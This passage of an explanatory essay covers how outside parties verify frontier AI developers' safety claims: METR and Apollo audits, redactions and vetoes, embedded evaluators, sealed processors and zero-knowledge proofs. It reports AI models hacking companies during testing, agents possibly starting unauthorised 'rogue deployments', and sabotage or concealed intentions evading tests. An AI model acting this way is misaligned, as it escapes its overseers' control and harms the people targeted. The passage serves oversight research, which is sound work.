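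Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want such reviews to become routine. They argue that publishing more documents can't create enough trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. They rank audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can vouch mainly for one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

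Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so even a favourable review leaves open the possibility that the developer fooled the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several members of this group work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out this kind of review and would gain influence if the plan succeeded.

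### What a review can add

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. In May, METR published a review in which it agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. METR thought the survey showed little because Anthropic had asked too few people, given them only coarse answer options and framed the questions badly. METR's own research had also found that people are poor at this kind of judgement.

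METR discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This barely affects the result. If all 20 people in a survey say no, as many as 14% of the whole staff could still plausibly say yes, and if 19 out of 19 say no, as many as 15% could. But a reader with only Anthropic's summary could not have found the mistake, and would have had no reason to wonder how carefully the company had handled the rest of the survey.

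METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI that speeds up AI research considerably before it can do all of that research. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have left out most of what a reader needed to know. A developer that reaches the right conclusion through a bad argument may use the same argument to reach the wrong conclusion about the next model.

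The review also came late. METR states in a footnote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that neither Anthropic's report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. METR was therefore confirming the safety of models that were no longer the ones people worried about.

An earlier review shows what a reviewer can learn by asking questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, assessed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to do lasting harm by sabotaging the work people gave it. Anthropic shared the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the model had to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably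 less skilled at this than its published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

METR also learned that an automated scan of the model's training environments had failed on 4% of them, and that Anthropic staff had done a basic check of that 4% by hand. None of this correspondence appeared in Anthropic's report. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden bad intentions from the company's tests.

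METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if people had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It relied on similar evidence in May. Using such evidence is reasonable for a model already on sale, but none exists when a company is deciding whether to release a model or uses one only internally. Reviewers would then have to rely almost entirely on inside access.

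### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Developers currently choose their own reviewers. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts see this as a threat to the reviewers' independence. Money is less of a threat in METR's case. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that it is funded by donations. But AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its evaluations and also uses for its own research and engineering. A developer that disliked METR's findings could withdraw that access.

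Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They also want people to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Anthropic has adopted part of this. For example, Anthropic's evaluators may not own shares in the company or take funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

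OpenAI's choice of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is more awkward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. That may be harmless as long as nobody mistakes the work for an audit, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

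The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories. Gujarat, a state in western India, requires heavily polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits, and plants traditionally hired their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

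Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful about the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

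This is strong evidence that auditors shade their findings in favour of clients who choose and pay them, but weaker evidence about how to fix AI reviews. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of random assignment from that of repeat measurements. Engineers could also check a reading by putting an instrument into the same chimney again, but nobody has an instrument that measures the risk of a model deceiving its developer. Gujarat had many auditors to assign and a regulator that could make plants admit them. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and a developer can turn them all away if review is voluntary.

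Fees matter less to METR than they did to the auditors in Gujarat, but METR needs access, so it has a similar reason to please the company it reviews. The repeat measurements used in Gujarat would be the easiest part for AI developers to copy. A second evaluator could redo a random tenth of the first one's work and publish how often the two disagreed. This would not require a regulator or many auditors, but the developer would have to give more outsiders access.

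### What the reviewer sees and for how long

A reviewer who reads only the developer's report can find bad reasoning but not what the developer overlooked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. On the scale of assurance levels, the review is AAL-1 at best.

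Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows what such a review can miss. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic went through 141,006 of its own test sessions and found that Claude models had hacked three companies. It had left out a set of sessions, and it did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August. A reviewer who checked the reasoning in Anthropic's first account could not have discovered the fourth incident. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that Anthropic then engaged METR to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. Access to records that the company has not selected is probably the biggest step from AAL-1 towards AAL-2.

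OpenAI allowed narrower access in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. These are sensible precautions against theft, but an employee may be reluctant to disclose something embarrassing in front of a colleague, which is presumably why METR later proposed that developers allow private interviews.

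The pilot lasted three weeks, and other reviews have run from one month to four. A longer review leaves time to follow up surprises and design new tests, but the company keeps changing its systems in the meantime. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it during their visit, and the public summary appeared on 22 October. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They would combine deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with extra reviews after a release or serious incident and automated monitoring of the software. Otherwise, a company that releases models every four to six weeks could keep quoting a favourable review of a model it had already replaced.

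### Vetoes and silent withdrawals

Reviewers often need the developer's permission to publish. This does more damage by keeping unfavourable reports from the public than by making favourable ones less trustworthy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20% of developers have a serious problem and half of all developers undergo a review, but outsiders don't know which half unless a report appears. Reviewers find the problem in 80% of the reviewed developers that have one, and wrongly report a problem in 10% of those that don't.

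| What the public sees | Chance that the developer has a serious problem |
|---|---|
| A favourable report, with or without a veto | 5% |
| An unfavourable report, possible only without a veto | 67% |
| No report, where developers cannot veto | 20% |
| No report, where developers veto every unfavourable one | 29% |
| A favourable report, where reviewers soften half of their unfavourable findings to get them published | 14% |

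The veto leaves a favourable report as informative as before, because the company would have allowed its publication anyway. The harm comes from blocking an unfavourable report, which should raise suspicion to 67%, because the resulting silence raises it only to 29%. The last row is more worrying for readers of published reports. If reviewers tone down their findings to avoid a veto, a favourable report becomes much weaker evidence, and readers can't tell which reports have been toned down.

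Developers with power over what outside reviewers publish have mostly not visibly used it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review and redact any part of it. They said that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. This is reassuring about that review, but readers can learn little from it about how Anthropic uses its veto, because any review it blocked would not have been published. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol carries a note that OpenAI could review it before publication. Readers of such a note know to allow for some softening, but not how much.

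METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

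The exercise came closer to AAL-2 than the reviews of single documents did, because it covered whole companies and relied on a good deal of non-public evidence. But METR let companies leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until they had approved the use of their information. Suppose ten companies had joined, five of them had serious problems, and those five had left. METR could have published an accurate report on the other five, and readers would have underestimated the industry's problems. Four well-known companies stayed to the end, so the option may have made no difference, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

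METR openly acknowledged that the arrangement depends on good relations with the companies, and that this had affected both the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds, and mentioned them in the public report only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. The report omits some interesting details that supported its main claims, without any notice to the reader. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

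METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves more trust for listing these compromises than it would for hiding them. One reader commented below the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which seems right for a voluntary pilot. The decision to avoid comparisons may be the most serious concession. A company with better safeguards than its competitors gains little from a report that doesn't show the difference, and without that reward unravelling is unlikely to start.

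### How to judge a redaction

Redaction, the removal of confidential passages before publication, is harder to object to than a veto, because a risk report can contain details that would help a competitor or a criminal. Readers still need to know whether the missing passages would have changed the conclusion, and a reviewer who has read the full report can tell them.

In its March review, METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria: how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they concerned any point on which METR and Anthropic substantially disagreed. Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to protecting intellectual property. METR accepted this, although one of those passages contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic attributed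 the fifth to public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate.

METR concluded that publishing the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one. The passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Readers can get little more reassurance than this about text that remains secret. But METR judged only what Anthropic cut from the report, not whether Anthropic should have included other information it had shared privately.

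In its summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. CNA reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the summary was complete. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

### The embedded schemes at Anthropic and OpenAI

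Amodei proposed in September 2026 that developers bring outside evaluators into their companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control in negotiations over what the reviewers could publish. On 14 October METR published its proposed terms, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR's negotiating position was probably stronger than in the spring, because Amodei had publicly committed Anthropic to letting evaluators in.

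Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is starting in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August report on chemical and biological weapons.

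OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms, so the publication rules in the OpenAI column below come from those terms.

| Term | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR in the top tier; SecureBio in the lowest; an early-stage partnership with Faculty; talks with others, including Hugging Face | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
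| Staff | Six from METR | Six from Apollo, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | What each assessment needs, such as saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | The agreed scope of each assessment |
| Subject | METR's own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, divided among the assessors |
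| What employees say | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Veto | None for METR; the lowest tier needs approval | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the content | May include evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

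The two schemes differ most in who decides what to look for. An evaluator with an employee's access can notice something nobody thought to ask about, such as a set of test sessions missing from a review. An assessor with a defined scope is more likely to answer a definite question. Apollo, for instance, will assess whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether the models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. If one of these claims is false, Apollo's report should make that clear. METR also has some freedom at OpenAI, where it will set its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

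Suppose an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a safeguard for a week. Under OpenAI's attestation rule, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, such as a log. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company against an employee who is mistaken or has a grudge, and a formal attestation would be harder to retract than a remark in a meeting. But Apollo may have to reveal what it heard to ask for confirmation, and OpenAI could then guess who had talked, so employees who realise this will say less.

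Mowshowitz calls the four assessors good choices and is glad that OpenAI is doing this. But he argues that the scheme falls well short of Altman's promise because nobody gets employee-level access, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also points out that OpenAI linked the scheme to its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with further embedded work to follow. It says in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the access will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", which is also a good argument for open-ended access.

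Anthropic's scheme has drawn criticism for being too small. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave important things unread. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

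Krell's objection is good, but it doesn't make the six useless. If METR freely chooses which records they read, a developer that doesn't know the choice in advance has to worry about every record. Excluding model architecture could be a more serious problem. Evaluators currently learn a lot by reading a model's written reasoning, and a new architecture might let a model do more of its thinking in a form that people can't read. METR might then notice the effects but be unable to find the cause.

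The companies' main reason for such limits is competition. According to CNA, they worry that an evaluator's staff could take proprietary information to a rival. The concern is plausible because few people have the skills for this work and the same employers want to hire them. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would help. But as another person familiar with such dealings told Reuters, information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. In those cases, no contract can fully satisfy both sides.

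### METR's findings on the pace of research at Anthropic

The closest thing to a first result came on 5 November, when METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had accused Anthropic in May of neglecting this subject. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the work on the reports had begun well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it. But the method was much the same. For about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

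METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On an index of benchmarks that Anthropic uses, it was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that number very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, because they had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is different from a company's.

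METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written internally. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers in that version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

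The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers a much firmer impression than Anthropic's own analysis supported. According to KSL, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody without inside access could have compared the public sentence with Anthropic's analysis, and this is the clearest case so far of a reviewer using a developer's own evidence to correct its published claim.

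Readers can't check the correction, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it. According to Infobae, METR admitted that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

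McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His defence, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes at length, was that an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The argument would apply whether or not the findings flattered Anthropic, which counts in its favour. It is also unclear whether they did. Anthropic had called for a slower pace, so two weeks before its stock market debut it might not have wanted people to hear that its own research was speeding up, but investors might have welcomed the news.

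In March, METR told readers that the redacted passages had hardly affected its conclusions. In November it told them that the redacted passages had affected its conclusions substantially. METR was free to disclose this, but readers still could not see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version of an audit to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A second evaluator could also read the unredacted report and say publicly whether it would have reached the same estimate, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. The public would then not have to rely on METR's judgement alone, though Anthropic would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets.

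## Technical proofs that keep the model secret

Even if Anthropic let a second evaluator read its unredacted reports, the public could not see the evidence and would have to trust the people who had. For some claims, a developer could instead use cryptography or special hardware to prove a result while keeping the underlying material secret. The developer wants to protect its weights, which competitors could copy, and an evaluator wants to protect its test questions.

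Suppose a biosecurity group writes a secret test of 200 multiple-choice questions, and a developer claims that its new model answers fewer than 40% of them correctly. Neither will show its files to the other, and the public has no particular reason to trust either of them.

### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

Much of the thinking about this problem goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., April 2020), whose 59 authors included Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Helen Toner. The report defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. Brundage and colleagues observed that airline passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. They made ten recommendations for building something similar around AI.

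Some of what the report recommended now exists. It called for research into third-party auditing, which METR and others have since begun to practise, and asked developers to share information about incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after their models' break-ins. It also recommended security features for AI chips, and Nvidia has built them into its H100. There has been less visible progress on its recommendation that a developer measure the computing power used in one project in great detail, though OpenAI's estimates for its October mathematics papers are a rough version of such a measurement. None of the ten recommendations mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which at the time worked only for small networks.

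### Fingerprints of models and tests

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment, which relies on a hash function. This is a public procedure that anyone can use to turn a file of any length into a short string of characters, the file's fingerprint. Changing one number in a model's weights produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

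In the example, the biosecurity group publishes a fingerprint of its questions, answers and scoring rule. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights before seeing any of the questions. If either side later uses a different file, the fingerprints won't match. Each side should add random characters to its file before hashing it, in case outsiders can guess the contents. Without them, a developer that committed to a score in whole percentages would reveal it, because anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and look for the match.

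The fingerprint produced by hashing a file doesn't show that the file is what its owner says it is. The developer could commit to a deliberately weakened model. Hashing also takes very little compute, so the developer could commit to ten models and later reveal only the one with the lowest score. Readers therefore need to know how many fingerprints the developer has published and whether the fingerprinted model is the one its customers use.

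Anthropic already uses commitments for software flaws. Its vulnerability disclosure dashboard lists a hash of each flaw's details, so the company can later show what it had found without helping attackers in the meantime. The "date committed" beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash, so outsiders can rely only on the day the hash appeared in public. No frontier developer seems to have published a similar hash of its flagship model or of a test for dangerous capabilities.

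### Running the test on a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and prevents anyone else, including the machine's owner, from accessing it. The manufacturer builds in a secret key, which the chip uses to sign a description of the software it is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run a test on such a processor without the developer or the auditor seeing the other's files.

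1. The processor starts up with published software, creates a new encryption key and signs a statement that the key belongs to it. Both sides check the signature.
2. The developer encrypts its weights so that only this processor can read them, and uploads them. The biosecurity group does the same with its questions and marking program.
3. The processor runs the test and outputs a single score.
4. It signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the marking program. The statement goes into a public log.
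5. When customers use the model on a processor of this kind, the software compares the weights with the log and stops if they differ.

A score on 200 questions can take only 201 values, which is less than one byte of information, so the biosecurity group couldn't use it to smuggle out the weights.

Everyone still has to trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have found several ways to attack such processors, such as inferring secrets from side effects of the computation. The two sides could repeat the test on chips from several makers, which would make a false score harder to produce, but the weights or the questions could also leak from each extra chip.

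Schnabl and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into the processor's limited memory. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU). 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the cost of the processor without its protections.) If each biology question took 1,000 tokens, the test would take 30 hours and cost about $12, a negligible amount for any developer.

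The compression is a bigger problem than the cost. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the original. With a similar drop on the biology test, a model that would have scored 45% could fall below the 40% threshold. The signed result would then report the compressed copy's score, even though the model that customers use would score above the threshold.

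Newer hardware makes this less of a problem. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements in which the protections on an H100 reduced throughput by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. But large models need many such chips, and in June 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that the protections could not yet cover several GPUs working together.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research in this area, but its stated aim is to secure the company's weights and its users' data. No frontier developer seems to have used a sealed processor to certify a safety test.

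### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a model it has committed to produced a certain answer, without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. These proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check the developer's claim that *A* times *B* equals *C*, a checker can choose a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

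If both sides do their arithmetic modulo a prime near 2 billion, the check will miss any error in *C* at most about once in 2 billion tries. The developer must commit to *C* before it learns *r*, or it could choose an error that *r* doesn't reveal. Full proof systems extend this kind of check to the whole model and add random numbers to hide the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They convert the model into a fixed list of arithmetic operations, run the test as usual, and then generate a proof for each answer that it came from weights with a certain fingerprint. A further proof can check all the others and reveal only the final score. If a customer later doubts which model wrote a reply, the developer can prove that the same weights produced it. South and colleagues demonstrated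 the method on small models, including a language model modelled on GPT-2.

The method hides the weights but leaves the questions public. An extension could hide the questions from the public too, but the developer would still see them, because generating the proof requires both the weights and the questions. The biosecurity group would therefore have to give the developer its test after the developer had committed to its weights. The developer couldn't train that model on the questions, but it could train the next one on them, so the group would need a new test for each model. A sealed processor avoids this problem because it keeps the questions hidden from the developer.

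Zero-knowledge proofs have become much faster. In 2024 the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, after 39 minutes of preparation. FlashProve still needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software for the same text.

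FlashProve is fast enough for the biology test. If each question filled the maximum of 1,024 tokens, one chip could prove all 200 answers in about half an hour, and a checker with an ordinary 24-thread computer would need just under an hour to verify the proofs. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

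Checkers no longer have to trust a chip maker, but they must trust the cryptography and the software. FlashProve's designers proved the protocol's main properties in Lean and wrote a slow reference verifier in the same language. The fast verifier has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. According to Infobae, an observer who timed the proofs might learn something about the weights.

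FlashProve also proves the output of a modified model. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds slightly differently depending on the hardware and how the software groups requests. The proof needs whole numbers, so the developer has to build an integer version of the model. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer version's first choice of token at every position. An honest developer would therefore often fail to prove its ordinary replies unless it served the integer version to customers.

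The difference matters less for a test score than for an exact reply. Solberg (2026) built a similar system, *Sable*, for models with about 30 billion parameters. For two of these models, the integer version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on a general knowledge test. If the gap is similar on other tests, a proved score of 31% on the biology test would be comfortably below the threshold, but 39% would not. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens at a time, but it doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them.

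### Cheaper checks

Some researchers reduce computation by proving only random parts of a run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to every intermediate result, then reveals a few that the checker picks at random, along with the weights involved. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. Song also checks only samples, but keeps the weights hidden and uses the ordinary floating-point computation instead of an integer version.

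Random checks catch large frauds better than small ones. If a checker examined three random parts of a computation, it would have about an 88% chance of catching a developer who had falsified half of the parts, but only a 3% chance if the developer had falsified one part in a hundred. Under Song's default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation behind every reply without being caught. Such checks may be good enough for a customer who suspects that a company has swapped in a cheaper model altogether. They are a poor basis for a claim that a model is below a threshold, because the developer may need to change only a few answers to get below it.

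Attestable, a start-up that sells proofs, has announced a system with a 16,000-token limit. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes the system's speeds as alpha results on a single H100, and Infobae notes that Attestable has not published its code. Outsiders therefore can't check the company's performance claims.

Frontier developers have not adopted any of these systems. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to use FlashProve at present. Anthropic suggests that evaluators could use it to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this use as technically feasible and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want such a check, since it would also show whether an insider had tampered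 with a model.

### What the biology test would prove

Suppose the developer and the biosecurity group do everything correctly, and the result is a score of 31%.

| What a listener might conclude | Does the signed result or proof support it? |
|---|---|
| Weights with this fingerprint produced the score | Yes, though perhaps in a compressed or integer version |
| The group had not changed its test since committing to it | Yes |
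| The score was 31% under the agreed instructions and scoring rule | Yes |
| Customers use the same model | Only if the developer also proves which model answers them |
| The model could not have scored higher with more help | No |
| A model that scores below 40% is safe | No |
| The developer has no more capable model | No |

The current tools may even make poor elicitation more likely. Many models do better if they can reason at length before answering, but FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens has to cover both the question and the reasoning, so the proved score could be well below what users would get. The developer could reduce doubts about elicitation by publishing the instructions and running the same model without the limit, but readers would have to trust the score from that run without a proof.

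Whether a low score means that the model is safe depends on the test. Suppose half of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones score high enough to be flagged, and that a developer whose model is flagged would lie about it half the time. A listener who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous should lower that estimate to 16% after an unproved report of a low score, or to 12% if the developer proves the score. If the test flagged 90% of dangerous models instead, an unproved report would lower the estimate to 12%, and a proved one would lower it to 3%. The developer would therefore gain about as much credibility from improving the weaker test as from proving its result.

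The developer may also have a more capable model that it didn't submit. A perfect proof about GPT-6 Astra, for example, would have revealed nothing about the stronger unreleased model that OpenAI credited with its Navier–Stokes proof. To rule out a hidden model, a developer would have to account for all of its computing power. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked developers to measure the computing power used in only a single project. For now, an employee or an embedded evaluator is more likely to discover a hidden model.

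## Legal penalties for false statements and protection for insiders

If a developer denied having a stronger model and an employee exposed the lie, the company would lose some of its reputation. The law can add a fine. Because only liars would have to pay it, the threat of a fine satisfies Spence's condition. It can turn cheap talk into a costly signal if the fine is large enough and the authorities have a reasonable chance of proving the lie.

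### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will lie when the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $50 million by falsely declaring a new model safe so that it can start selling it sooner. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the authorities will prove the lie, only a fine above $1 billion will deter it.

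California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, an amount this developer earns about every ten minutes. The table compares SB 53 with three other laws.

| Law | Largest fine for this developer | Expected cost of the lie | Chance of proof needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $50,000 | Even certainty would not be enough |
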